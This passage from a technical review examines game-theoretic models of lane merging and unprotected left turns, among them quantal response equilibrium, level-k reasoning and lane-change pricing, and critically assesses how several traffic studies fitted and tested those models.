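| 0.2 | 38% | 15% | none |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 80%, 1.6% |
| 1 | 28% | 8% | 95%, almost 0% |
| Very large | 21% | 4.6% | 100%, 0% |

Under QRE, a bolder merging driver goes more often, which was not the case in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the merging driver has aggressiveness β = 0.5 and values a contested merge at −3.5 instead of −10. With λ = 0.2, this driver goes 54% of the time instead of 38%, and the through driver goes 28% of the time instead of 38%. With λ = 0.5, the only solution has the merging driver going 81% of the time and the through driver 1.5%. The bolder driver usually goes first, without any added rule about who leads. People in the matching pennies experiments also chose an action more often when its prize rose.

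However, allowing for errors doesn't always determine who goes first. When the two drivers are equally bold and λ is above about 0.31, the game has three solutions: the even one and two uneven ones, in which one driver usually goes and the other usually holds back. A program usually finds a QRE by guessing one driver's probabilities, calculating the other's response and repeating until the numbers stop changing. With λ = 1, a first guess that the through driver keeps speed 20% of the time leads to the solution in which the merging driver usually goes first, while a first guess of 40% leads to the one in which the through driver does. If the program updates both drivers at once from equal guesses, it alternates endlessly between both drivers almost always going and both almost never going.

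### Fitting errors to an on-ramp

Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, fitted a QRE to 45 minutes of NGSIM recordings from an on-ramp to Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They counted an encounter each time the rear of a car on the ramp passed the front of a car in the adjacent lane, which happened 735 times. They dropped encounters in which either vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h, leaving 397. Merging cars averaged 31 km/h and through cars 17 km/h, which means many merging drivers were passing a slow queue.

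The merging driver counts as merging if they take the gap in front of the through driver, immediately or later. The through driver counts as giving way if their acceleration at the moment of the encounter is −0.25 m/s² or lower. Arbis and Dixit set the threshold slightly below zero to allow for noise in the data. The rule doesn't separate courtesy from ordinary car-following, since a driver who slows because the car ahead is slowing also counts as giving way.

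The payoffs are as follows, with the merging driver's first.

| | Through driver gives way | Through driver doesn't give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver merges** | 0, G | a₁v², b₁w² |
| **Merging driver doesn't merge** | a₀ + a₂d, G | a₀ + a₂d, 0 |

Here v is the merging car's speed, w is the through car's speed and d is the merging car's distance from the end of the acceleration lane. The squared speeds stand for the severity of a crash. The through driver's payoff for giving way is

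G = b₀ + b₂ · (through car's distance from the end of the lane) + b₃ · (speed of the car ahead − w) + b₄ · (v − w).

The model has no separate λ, because the fitted coefficients already include the drivers' precision.

Arbis and Dixit estimated the coefficients and the equilibrium together:

1. Start with a 40% probability that the merging driver merges and a 50% probability that the through driver gives way.
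2. Find the coefficients that make the recorded choices most likely, given those beliefs.
3. Use the coefficients to calculate new probabilities for each encounter.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities as beliefs, for ten rounds in all.

Most of the coefficients have plausible signs. Merging drivers are more willing to wait when they have more lane left (a₂ is positive), perhaps because they want to pass more of the queue. Through drivers give way more readily early in the lane (b₂ is positive). Arbis and Dixit see a lack of coordination here, because merging drivers most want to enter where through drivers are least willing to let them. Through drivers also give way less often when the car ahead is pulling away from them (b₃ is negative) and more often to a faster merging car (b₄ is positive). A contested merge reduces the through driver's payoff by an amount that grows with the square of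 speed (b₁ is negative).

The merging driver's crash term is harder to explain. Its coefficient is

a₁ = 0.00157 + 0.00010 · (speed of the car ahead in the target lane − v).

This is negative only when the car ahead is more than about 16 km/h slower than the merging car. On average it was 14 km/h slower, so the two parts nearly cancel, and a contested merge is worth about as much to the average merging driver as an uncontested one. Merging drivers may not fear a slow car that fails to brake. The −0.25 m/s² rule may also label many encounters as contested when neither driver saw a conflict.

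The fitted game has a single solution at the average values because the merging driver's choice hardly depends on the through driver's. The starting probabilities therefore matter less here than in the merging example. They could still matter in encounters where a₁ is strongly negative, and Arbis and Dixit used only one pair.

### What the totals can prove

Arbis and Dixit tested the model on ten random splits of the encounters, each time fitting it to 70% of the encounters and predicting the other 30%. The table gives averages over the ten test sets, each with 119 encounters.

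| | Observed | Standard deviation | Expected by the model | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 45.30 | 5.27 | 44.67 | 5.27 |
| Yields | 23.00 | 4.30 | 25.44 | 4.47 |

Arbis and Dixit conclude that QRE accurately models both the mean and the variance of drivers' choices. Their test is much too weak to support this, because it compares totals, which a model can match while being wrong about which drivers merge. For example, a rule that gives every merging driver a 38% chance of merging, whatever the traffic, would also predict about 45 merges. The standard deviations add no further evidence, because they were calculated as √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of encounters and p the probability of the action, so a model that gets p right also gets the standard deviation right. Arbis and Dixit also don't report how a Nash version of the model performs on the same data, so the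 test doesn't show that allowing for errors improves the predictions.

A more basic problem is that the yielding figures are inconsistent. In the table that describes all 397 encounters, 53.9% of through drivers give way. At that rate, the 119 test encounters would include about 64 yields, but the test table has 23, or about 19%. That difference is too large to come from splitting the data randomly.

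It is hard to tell which figure is right. At the average speeds and distances, the fitted coefficients imply that about 16% of through drivers give way, which agrees with the test table. But the through drivers' accelerations had a mean of −0.13 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.88 m/s², so if they were roughly normally distributed, about 45% would be below the threshold, which is closer to the descriptive table. The starting value of 50% also fits that table, because Arbis and Dixit chose it to be close to the observed rate. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the model's results for merging are more trustworthy than its results for yielding.

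A larger study shows how little can be learned from totals. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, fitted a QRE to 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. They used a clustering algorithm to label each driver's behaviour as cooperative or defective. For example, a through driver who slowed down usually counted as cooperative. In test sets of 2,291 encounters, the model predicted 1,342 cooperative lane changers and 633 cooperative through drivers, compared with observed averages of 1,347 and 631.

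Chung and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't measure accuracy in individual encounters, so they also had the model predict which of the four combinations of behaviour occurred in each one. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, was only 0.48. The model identified 27% of the encounters in which only the through driver cooperated. Prediction is difficult partly because the two kinds of behaviour overlap.

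They also estimated λ separately for each role. It averaged 2.13 for through drivers and 1.53 for lane changers, which they interpret as a sign that through drivers decide more consistently. The two values can't be compared this way because each group has its own payoff coefficients, and a higher λ with proportionally smaller coefficients gives exactly the same predictions. The fitting method also penalised large coefficients, which favours the highest allowed λ, 10. Since the reported averages are well below 10, they probably reflect where the search stopped.

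Other researchers have extended QRE to more actions and to discretionary lane changes. *A Game-Theory-Based Approach to Modeling Lane-Changing Interactions on Highway On-Ramps* (2023) lets the through driver accelerate, slow down or hold speed, so holding speed no longer counts as refusing to give way. In *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) report that over 91.5% of their predictions agreed with NGSIM recordings, and that drivers became more precise as the lane change went on. Their model predicted better than Talebpour's, but Talebpour's is a Bayesian game, so the models differ in more than whether they allow for driver errors.

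### Thinking one or two steps ahead

Level-k models assign each driver a limited depth of reasoning. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering what others might do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. The modeller works upwards from level 0, so never has to choose between equilibria.

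The choice of the level-0 rule plays that role instead. In the merging example, going is the best response only if the other driver goes less than 3/14 of the time.

| Level-0 rule | Level-1 driver | Level-2 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Go half the time | Waits | Goes |
| Always go | Waits | Goes |
| Always hold back | Goes | Waits |

Whether a level-1 driver is timid or pushy therefore depends on how the model assumes drivers who don't think ahead will behave. In the first two rows, a level-1 driver waits and a level-2 driver goes, so the two don't conflict when they meet. Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers both go. The level-2 drivers contest the merge because each mistakes the other for a level-1 driver and responds correctly to that belief, whereas in QRE a contested merge results from a driver's error in choosing an action.

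Modellers choose different level-0 rules. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), a level-0 driver assumes that everyone else will yield, so level 0 is the aggressive type. In a motorway simulator by Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), described in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, a level-0 driver stays in lane, brakes if a car is close ahead and otherwise keeps a constant speed.

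Cognitive hierarchy models change what higher-level drivers believe about others. A level-2 driver expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers instead of only level-1 drivers. Suppose that level-0 drivers always go and level-1 drivers always wait. The level-2 driver goes if level-0 drivers make up 14% of the two groups, but waits if they make up 30%, because the risk of meeting one is then too high. In the level-k model, the level-2 driver goes in both cases. The cognitive hierarchy assumption seems more realistic, since a driver who has met both kinds of driver will probably allow for both.

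### A simulator full of level-k drivers

Li and Oyler's group wanted to test automated cars in simulated traffic before the cars reached the road. The simulated drivers share a three-lane motorway and can keep their speed, accelerate or brake (gently or hard), or change lanes. They see only rough categories, such as whether the car ahead is close or far and whether the gap is shrinking. Their reward is a weighted sum of safety, speed, headway and effort. Entering another car's safety zone incurs a penalty of 10,000, while the other terms have weights of 5 or 1.

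Li and colleagues trained the drivers with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded actions more frequent. They put a learner among level-0 cars until it became a level-1 driver, then trained a new learner among copies of that driver to produce level 2. They stopped at level 2 because experiments rarely find people who reason at level 3. Since the other cars' behavior stays fixed while each driver learns, the method can handle many vehicles, and they simulated up to 30.

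The level-2 drivers learned to allow for other cars changing lanes. In one simulated scene, a level-2 car had a clear road ahead but held its speed beside another car in case that car moved over, where a level-1 car would have accelerated. Even so, level-2 cars entered other cars' safety zones more often in level-1 traffic than level-1 cars did in level-0 traffic, probably because level-1 cars change lanes and are harder to predict. Because the surrounding traffic differed, the result doesn't mean that thinking further ahead makes a driver less safe.

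The group tested automated cars in traffic made up of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers. They took these shares from an experiment on coordination games, not from observations of driving. The shares strongly affect how often both drivers go. In the merging example with level-0 drivers who go half the time, a random driver from this mixture goes with probability 35%, so both drivers go in about 12% of encounters. If the shares of levels 1 and 2 were swapped, both would go in about 42%.

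In the simulator, a leader-follower planner and a decision-tree planner both drove without incident among level-0 cars but had frequent safety-zone violations in the mixed traffic. The decision-tree planner compared sequences of two actions and assumed that other cars would keep their speed and lane. Many of the two planners' violations happened when two cars moved into the same lane at once, or when the automated car started to overtake just as the car in front pulled out.

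Which planner was safer depended on how the planners were set up. In the conference version, *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing* by Li, Oyler and colleagues, the leader-follower planner had fewer collisions. They suggested that treating two other cars as decision makers helped. In the longer paper, the decision tree was safer and faster, although it still ignored other drivers' decisions. By then the planners could brake hard, and the tree judged its plans by the same reward as the simulated drivers instead of by headway alone. The reversal suggests that these changes mattered more than the game theory. With 20 cars on the road, adjusting two of the tree's settings reduced the share of 200-second runs with a violation from 31.8% to 27.5%.

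### Twenty-five models at one intersection

The simulator's drivers were never fitted to recorded traffic. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared several kinds of limited reasoning on a single set of traffic recordings. They filmed a busy signalised intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with a drone and tracked 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points. They analysed 12,526 games involving vehicles turning left or right.

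Each game has two layers. Drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a trajectory for the next five seconds. The payoffs combine distance from other vehicles, respect for pedestrians' right of way and progress, with fixed weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The 25 models belong to three families, which differ in how drivers choose the manoeuvre:

- In the level-0 models, drivers ignore other people's reasoning. Optimists choose the action with the best possible outcome, and pessimists choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad.
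- In the level-1 models, some drivers behave like this and the rest respond to them.
- In the Nash models with errors, drivers aim for a pure equilibrium but sometimes choose another action, less often the more it would cost them.

All three families of models use a logit rule for driver errors. The Nash family resembles quantal response equilibrium (QRE), but its drivers don't allow for each other's errors. QRE itself was not among the models.

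The models also differ in how many trajectories a driver considers for each of the other drivers' manoeuvres. In the simplest versions, the driver considers only a typical trajectory. In others, the driver also considers the extremes allowed by the lane and the manoeuvre's speed limits, or random variations around the typical trajectory.

The Nash models with errors performed best overall. Their solutions were closest to the recorded manoeuvres, and the versions that included extreme trajectories had the best statistical fit. In 30 random splits of the data, the family also predicted unseen manoeuvres better than the other two families. But the Nash model that considered only a single typical trajectory predicted worse than all 24 other models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend a level-0 or level-1 model for an automated car that has time to consider only one trajectory per driver.

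Some of the Nash family's advantage comes from how the study measures errors. When a game has several equilibria, the study compares the driver's action with whichever equilibrium makes the error smallest. In the merging example, merging belongs to one pure equilibrium and waiting to the other, so the measured error is zero whatever the driver does. The predictions on unseen data are a fairer test, because a model that allows both actions without error has to give each a probability of 50%. It would then predict that both drivers go in a quarter of encounters in the merging example, however precise the drivers are.

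The ranking also depends on the fixed payoff weights, which Sarkar and Czarnecki plan to learn from data in future work. No model was best in every situation. The estimated precision varied much more between situations than between models, and was especially high for drivers in the middle of a right turn or facing a red light. An optimistic level-0 model, which assumes no strategic reasoning, best described drivers who accelerated or braked hard, with the highest average precision.

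## Unprotected left turns

The running example fits a left turn across oncoming traffic as well as a merge, because the turning driver can go or wait and the through driver can slow down or keep speed. Two cars that have merged share a lane, so a slow car that squeezes in keeps delaying the car behind it. After a left turn, however, the cars drive off in different directions, so the conflict ends as soon as one of them has passed the conflict point, and the other can then accelerate.

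*Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) counts 32 conflict points between vehicles at a standard four-armed junction. The vehicles' paths cross at 16 of these points, and 12 of those crossings involve a left turn.

The law also gives the through driver priority, which can affect the game in two ways. It can lead both drivers to expect the wait/keep speed equilibrium without changing any payoff, and it can make turning less attractive. Suppose the turning driver takes the merging driver's place in the running example and loses r points for turning in front of a through driver, even one who slows down. If r is above 3, waiting is better whatever the through driver does, and wait/keep speed is the only equilibrium. If r is below 3, turn/yield remains a second equilibrium, so a driver who only mildly dislikes breaking the rule may still turn when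 the through driver seems likely to slow down.

### Measuring how close the cars come

A car's time to the conflict point is its distance from that point divided by its speed. For example, a turning car 15.5 metres away at 4 m/s needs 3.9 seconds, and a through car 33.7 metres away at 8 m/s needs 4.2 seconds. They would arrive 0.3 seconds apart, so one of the drivers has to change speed to avoid a collision.

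This calculation fails for a turning driver who has stopped, because the time becomes infinite. Qin and colleagues give a version that includes the acceleration a:

t = √((v/a)² + 2d/a) − v/a,

where v is the speed and d the distance. A car that starts from rest 8 metres away and accelerates at 1 m/s² arrives after 4 seconds.

Post-encroachment time is the time between the first car leaving the conflict area and the second car reaching it. Qin and colleagues write it as the difference between the two cars' values of d/v, but that is a forecast of the difference in arrival times and leaves out how long the first car takes to clear the area. If each car has to travel 7 metres to clear it, a turning car at 4 m/s takes 1.75 seconds and a through car at 14 m/s takes 0.5 seconds. If the second car arrives 2 seconds after the first, the post-encroachment time is 0.25 seconds when the turning car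 goes first and 1.5 seconds when the through car does. The same difference in arrival times is therefore much more dangerous when the slow car goes first.

All three measures need a known conflict point, so most models give each car a fixed path. Drivers cut the corner or swing wide, which moves the point. *Unprotected Left-Turn Behavior Model Capturing Path Variations at Intersections* (Zhao, Knoop and colleagues, 2023) models this variation in paths.

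### Turn or wait

Rahmati and Talebpour modelled the left turn as a simultaneous game in 2017 and solved it for a Nash equilibrium. Rahmati, Hosseini and Talebpour extended the model in *Helping Automated Vehicles With Left-Turn Maneuvers* (2021). According to Lian, Zhang and colleagues in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, the extension adds a leader-follower structure. The turning driver can turn or wait, and the through driver can keep driving or decelerate. Each payoff is the sum of a value calculated from the traffic situation and a random error.

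The meaning of the error depends on who can't observe it. If only the researcher can't, the drivers still play an ordinary game, and the error accounts for the researcher's wrong predictions. If the drivers can't observe each other's errors either, the leader has to allow for the follower doing something unexpected. Suppose the turning driver leads in the running example, and the through driver fails to slow down for a turn with probability e. The expected payoff from turning is then 3 − 13e. If waiting reliably gives the turning driver 1, turning is better only when e is below 2/13, or about 15%, so even a fairly predictable follower can remove the advantage of leading.

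Rahmati and colleagues collected their data in a field test using the sensors of automated vehicles, so an automated car can measure everything the model needs. They report that the model captures drivers' behaviour well and handles uncertainty about the surroundings. Lian and colleagues cite 82.1% accuracy for the simultaneous version in predicting whether a driver turns or waits. That figure is not evidence for the leader-follower version, and like Kang and Rakha's 88% for merging, it is hard to judge without knowing how often drivers made the more common choice.

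People might also drive differently when they know the other car is automated. Rahmati (2022), in *Modeling interactions in a collaborative connected automated transportation system*, calls this an unanswered question and notes that most research on mixed traffic assumes they won't.

Researchers can partly measure whether drivers decide at the same time or one after the other. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured when drivers first changed speed in six sets of recorded trajectories. Five of the sets contained conflicts between cars from different directions, including left turns and roundabouts. Depending on the set, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34% to 55% of these conflicts, and one driver clearly changed speed first in 34% to 53%. In 83% to 96% of the conflicts with a clear order, that order reversed at most once.

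Li, Nie and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower games each suit some encounters. That is reasonable as far as timing goes, but the driver who changes speed first isn't necessarily the leader. A leader in the running example acts first in order to go first, whereas a through driver who brakes early acts first and gives way. Across all types of encounter, about 64% of the reactions they detected began within 0.4 seconds of the other driver's change in speed. Few drivers can notice and respond to such a change that quickly, so many of these apparent reactions probably had another cause.

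### Priority without signals

In the 2019 model by Li and colleagues, the driver nearer the junction leads, or the one nearer the exit if both cars are already inside. The through driver's priority over a driver turning left counts only if the two cars are about equally far away. Suppose a turning car is 10 metres from the junction at 3 m/s and a through car is 15 metres away at 10 m/s. The turning driver leads, even though the through car will arrive in 1.5 seconds and the turning car in 3.3. This matters little in the paper's simulations, where every car started at 2 to 4 m/s and the nearer car usually arrived first. It would matter at a traffic light, where through traffic is often much faster than turning traffic.

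Because of the reaction delay, the follower in this model can't respond to the leader's current action. The follower therefore cautiously chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and the leader anticipates this. In the running example, when the turning driver is the follower, they wait and the through driver keeps speed. If the leader holds back, a Stackelberg follower would turn, but this follower still waits in case the leader speeds up.

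If both drivers consider themselves followers, both stop. Li and colleagues let stopped cars break this deadlock by edging forward at random. A higher probability of moving shortens the wait but makes it more likely that both cars move at once. If each car moves with probability 50% at every step, at least one moves in 75% of steps, but in a third of those both do. With a probability of 10%, both move in only about 5% of the steps in which either does, but the cars wait more than five steps on average before one moves.

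Li and colleagues ran 100 random simulations for each combination of junction size (three, four or five arms) and number of cars (two to ten). No collisions or deadlocks occurred with two or four cars at a junction with three or four arms. With ten cars at a five-armed junction, all the cars got through safely in 84% of runs. Most of the collisions happened when several stopped cars edged forward at once. Every car followed the same priority rules, so the results don't show how the model performs when drivers ignore them. Li and colleagues also reproduced two scenes filmed at a junction in Canmore, Alberta, with satisfactory accuracy. Two scenes are too few to estimate how often the model would be wrong.

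Priority can also be a matter of degree. Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, give each road user a priority value from −1, for a driver facing a red light, to 1, for a pedestrian on a crossing. When two drivers both have a green light, the one going straight gets a value between 0 and 0.25, and the one turning gets a value between −0.25 and 0. A turning driver's duty to give way counts for much less than a red light, which seems right, since the turning driver may go whenever the gap is long enough.

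Shu and colleagues used these numbers in a differential game, in which the vehicles' positions and speeds change continuously, and tested the method on a full-size shuttle bus. *Human Inspired Autonomous Intersection Handling Using Game Theory* applies a simpler differential game, with linear equations of motion and quadratic costs, to left turns.

### Fifteen combinations of acceleration

Lian and colleagues model the left turn in finer detail, with both drivers choosing an acceleration at every time step. The turning driver chooses −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the through driver chooses −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s², which gives 15 combinations. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

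Each driver's payoff is a weighted sum of three terms:

- Safety is the driver's time to the conflict point plus the difference in arrival times.
- Efficiency is minus the time the driver needs to reach the exit lane at the current speed.
- The traffic-rule term is 0.5 for the turning driver and 1 for the through driver.

Let t₁ be the arrival time of the driver who will arrive first and t₂ that of the other. The first driver's safety term is t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) = t₂, so it doesn't change if that driver speeds up or slows down a little. The second driver's is t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) = 2t₂ − t₁, so each extra second of delay adds 2. Before weighting, the payoffs favor braking by the second driver and accelerating by the first, regardless of who has priority. This is close to Li and colleagues' rule that the nearer driver leads, but with time in place of distance.

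The traffic-rule term is meant to favour the through driver, but it has the same value in all 15 combinations. A turning driver gets 0.5 whether they cut in or wait. With a fixed weight, the term would add the same amount to every payoff and have no effect on a Nash equilibrium or a QRE. It affects choices here only because Lian and colleagues let the weights vary with the drivers' actions. If the weight were 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for accelerating, for example, the term would add 0.15 to the turning driver's payoff for waiting and 0.10 for accelerating. The term then works as a bonus for particular actions that has no built-in connection to the law, and the fitting procedure sets its size.

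Lian and colleagues justify these varying weights by arguing that drivers care about different things when they accelerate and when they brake. For example, when the through driver keeps speed, the turning driver's fitted weight on safety is 0.66 for braking, 0.72 for keeping speed and 0.40 for accelerating. On average, the turning driver gives safety more weight than the through driver does.

| Weight | Starting value | Turning driver, fitted mean | Through driver, fitted mean |
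|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Efficiency | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Traffic rule | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The difference between the drivers is plausible, but the weights may be a poor measure of what drivers value. The model compares actions by their effect over a single time step. In the example with the turning car 15.5 metres away, accelerating at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second shortens the time to the conflict point by only 0.09 seconds compared with keeping a constant speed. A change in the safety weight from 0.72 to 0.40 is very large by comparison. The fitted weights could therefore mainly reflect how often drivers accelerate and brake, and depend little on the traffic situation.

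The precision λ also varies with the driver's distance from the conflict point. The through driver's λ rises as the car gets closer, and the turning driver's peaks at 12 metres. Lian and colleagues interpret this as a change in how rational the drivers are. But for the same starting speed, a given change in speed alters the arrival time only a quarter as much at 10 metres as at 40 metres. If drivers relied only on the safety term and were equally decisive at both distances, the fitted λ would be four times as high at 10 metres. Part of the rise could therefore come from the units of the payoff.

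### How well the model predicts recorded turns

Lian and colleagues fitted the model to CitySim, a dataset of vehicle trajectories from drone video. They used 132 minutes of video from two signalised junctions in Florida where drivers may turn left on a green light while oncoming traffic also has green. They extracted 819 frames from this video in which a turning car and a car going straight were in conflict.

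The fitting procedure resembles the one Arbis and Dixit used for merging, but it starts with equal probabilities for all actions and uses a small neural network to find the weights and the values of λ. The probabilities settled after 15 rounds.

The model correctly predicted 78.8% of the turning drivers' choices of acceleration and 78.5% of the through drivers' in the test data. Lian and colleagues consider this satisfactory compared with the 82.1% for predicting whether a driver would turn or wait, because an acceleration is harder to predict than a choice between two manoeuvres. This holds if all the accelerations are about equally common, but a driver who holds a steady speed has an acceleration of 0 in every frame, so always predicting 0 might also do well. The paper doesn't report how accurate that would be.

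A more serious problem is that the test data may not be independent of the training data. Lian and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest, but they don't say whether they kept the frames from each encounter together. The video has 30 frames a second, so a five-second encounter could supply up to 150 frames, each almost identical to the next. If the researchers split consecutive frames at random, about 91% of the test frames would have an immediate neighbour in the training data. A model could then score well by copying the driver's behaviour from a frame a thirtieth of a second away. The problem would be smaller or absent if they used frames further apart or split the data by encounter.

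They also kept the parameters from whichever stage of training had the highest accuracy on the test data, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. The model is also large for the amount of data, with 90 weights, of which 60 can vary independently, plus the values of λ, all fitted to about 570 frames. Smoothing the weights across neighbouring actions reduces this freedom, but a test on encounters from a different junction would be much more convincing.

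### A thousand simulated turns

Lian and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated encounters with three models: the fitted QRE model, the same model with its starting parameters, and one that used a pure Nash equilibrium. The cars started 10 to 40 metres from the conflict point at 10 to 36 km/h.

| | Fitted QRE | Unfitted QRE | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19 | 15 | 23 |
| Mean time until both cars finish | 9.11 s | 9.17 s | 10.20 s |
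| Mean fuel use of both cars | 37.16 mL | 37.22 mL | 42.98 mL |

Fitting the model to recordings of real drivers made the encounters 0.7% faster, and there were four more collisions. None of the differences in collisions is large enough to rule out chance. The unfitted model already had almost all of the improvement over the Nash model. The paper's significance tests show that the fitted model is faster than the Nash model, but they don't compare the fitted model with the unfitted one.

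Much of that improvement probably comes from how the simulation turns probabilities into movement. The Nash cars carry out a single action, such as braking at 2 m/s². The QRE cars mix their most likely action with the average of all their possible actions, and the average has the most weight when they are far from the conflict point. In one of the paper's examples, the through driver's most likely action was to brake at 2 m/s², with a probability of 29%, but the mixing formula gave braking of about 0.35 m/s². Mixing saves time and fuel, but it also removes the errors that QRE is meant to describe, such as braking or accelerating hard by mistake. A fairer comparison would draw each QRE car's action at random from its probabilities at each step.

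The collision counts also depend on how hard the cars can brake. The simulated cars brake at no more than 1 m/s², while real cars can brake several times harder. At that limit, a turning car travelling at 36 km/h needs 50 metres to stop, which is further than any car starts from the conflict point. In about 42% of the possible starts, the turning driver can't stop before the conflict point, and in about 5% neither driver can. Many of these encounters can still end safely if one car gets through first, but some of the collisions may have been unavoidable under any of the three models.

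The paper's two worked examples show how hard it is to judge safety from post-encroachment time. In the first, both cars travel at 10.8 km/h and the through car is about a metre closer. In the Nash model, the through driver brakes and lets the turning car go first, and the post-encroachment time is 4.69 seconds. In the fitted QRE model, the through driver goes first and the time is 1.16 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds in the unfitted model. Lian and colleagues count the 1.16 seconds as an advantage over Nash because it is shorter, and over the unfitted model because it is longer. Both readings can be right, since a long gap wastes time and a very short one is dangerous, but without a target value any result can look like an improvement.

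The QRE outcome in this example seems more natural because the driver with priority goes first while the turning driver creeps forward. But finishing sooner than the Nash model doesn't establish the paper's claim that the QRE model is more realistic. That claim needs a comparison with what real drivers did from the same starting positions.

### Estimating the other driver's style

The QRE model describes average drivers, but a turning driver needs to know whether this through driver is likely to slow down. Level-k models, in which each driver assumes the others think one step less, can be used to estimate this during the encounter. Li and colleagues describe one as a rival to their leader-follower model. Its level-0 drivers treat every other car as stationary, which makes them aggressive, and its level-1 drivers are the most cautious.

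At each step, the car compares the other driver's actual acceleration with the acceleration each level predicts. It raises the probability of the closest level by a fixed amount, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If three levels start at 33% each and the amount is 20 percentage points, the closest level rises to 44% after one step. If all the levels predict the same acceleration, the probabilities stay the same. The car then chooses the action with the best expected result.

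In *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model for autonomous vehicle considering interaction styles*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply level-k reasoning to left turns at junctions without signals. They derived a measure of interaction style from recorded driving, and their automated car estimates it for the other drivers in real time. The car plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. In simulation, the car estimated the styles accurately and drove more safely than cars using the comparison methods.

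*Evaluation of Drivers' Interaction Ability at Social Scenarios* (2024) calculates what a rational driver with a given driving style would do and scores real drivers by how far they depart from it. It applies this method to unprotected left turns in China and the United States. The score depends on the choice of payoffs, since a driver who departs from the benchmark may want something the payoffs leave out.

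A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how a car can misjudge another driver's style. Three cars arrived at a crossroads together, one going straight and two turning left. The first turning car estimated the others' levels, while the other two cars followed the priority rules. The second turning car had priority over the first, but it waited for the car going straight. The first car wrongly took this as a sign of a cautious driver and turned ahead of the second. The second car gave way, and nobody crashed.

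## The cost of selfish play and the effect of caring about the other driver

In the running example, each pure equilibrium gives the two drivers 4 points in total, and no other outcome gives more. The mixed equilibrium gives them an average of 6/14, or about 0.43, so drivers who randomise lose almost 90% of the available points. Most of the loss comes from the 62% of encounters in which both drivers hold back. They forgo 4 points each time, which lowers the average total by 2.5 points. Both drivers go in only 4.6% of encounters, but each of these is 24 points worse than an orderly merge, which lowers the average by another 1.1 points.

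The drivers in the merging example lose points because they fail to coordinate, so a rule about who goes first solves their problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players get 2 points each instead of 3 even if each knows exactly what the other will do. This problem remains until the players' goals or the consequences of their actions change.

The size of the loss also means little unless a point is worth the same to both drivers, which an equilibrium doesn't require.

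### A gap of a third of a cent

Ji and Levinson measure both drivers' costs in dollars, which makes the costs easy to add. They solve the same discretionary lane-change game in two ways. In the user-optimal solution, each driver minimises their own weighted cost of crash risk and lost time. In the social-optimal solution, the drivers take the pair of actions with the lowest total cost.

In the simulated encounter, the merging car starts 15 to 30 metres behind a slower through car in the next lane. With the merging car at 20 m/s and the through car at 15 m/s, the result depends on the starting distance.

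| Starting distance | Selfish drivers | Total cost compared with the social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.2 m | Choose at random | Much higher |
| 19.2 to 22.8 m | Refuse to cooperate | Higher, though the selfish merging driver's own cost is lower |
| Above 22.8 m | Merging driver changes lanes, through driver doesn't yield | Practically the same |

Ji and Levinson call the difference in the middle range the social gap. It is at most $0.0031, and it falls to $0.0018 when the merging car travels at 22 m/s, because the manoeuvre ends sooner. The higher speed also widens the range in which the drivers choose at random.

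At their value of $25 an hour, $0.0031 is worth just under half a second of one driver's time. The dollar figure is probably not accurate to four decimal places, because it depends on how they scaled down the crash cost during calibration.

The much larger loss at short distances may partly come from their solution rule. The rule gives a driver a definite action only if that action is dominant, and otherwise uses the mixed equilibrium. In the running example, it would return the total of 0.43 and miss both equilibria worth 4.

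Real drivers also seem less selfish than the user-optimal model assumes. The model predicted that nearly all merging drivers would accelerate and almost no through drivers would yield. In 744 recorded lane changes, the typical probability of accelerating was about 74%, and about 12% of through drivers yielded. Courtesy could explain the difference, but so could caution.

Ji and Levinson propose charging drivers for inappropriate lane changes in congested traffic, or programming automated cars to take the social gap into account. An automated car could also match the other car's speed early, to avoid the short-distance encounters in which neither driver can predict the other.

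### Putting a price on a lane change

Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023) developed the first proposal in *Pricing lane changes*. The merging driver pays a toll for changing lanes, and the through driver receives a reward for yielding. A local scheme calculates both amounts separately for each encounter, to bring the equilibrium as close as possible to an outcome where neither driver could do better without making the other worse off. A global scheme charges the same toll to everyone who changes lanes at the same time and place, with the toll set to even out the number of vehicles in each lane.

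They simulated 640 metres of motorway for 30 minutes. The table gives the results for heavy traffic, with 2,000 vehicles per hour in each lane.

| | Local tolls | Global toll |
|---|---|---|
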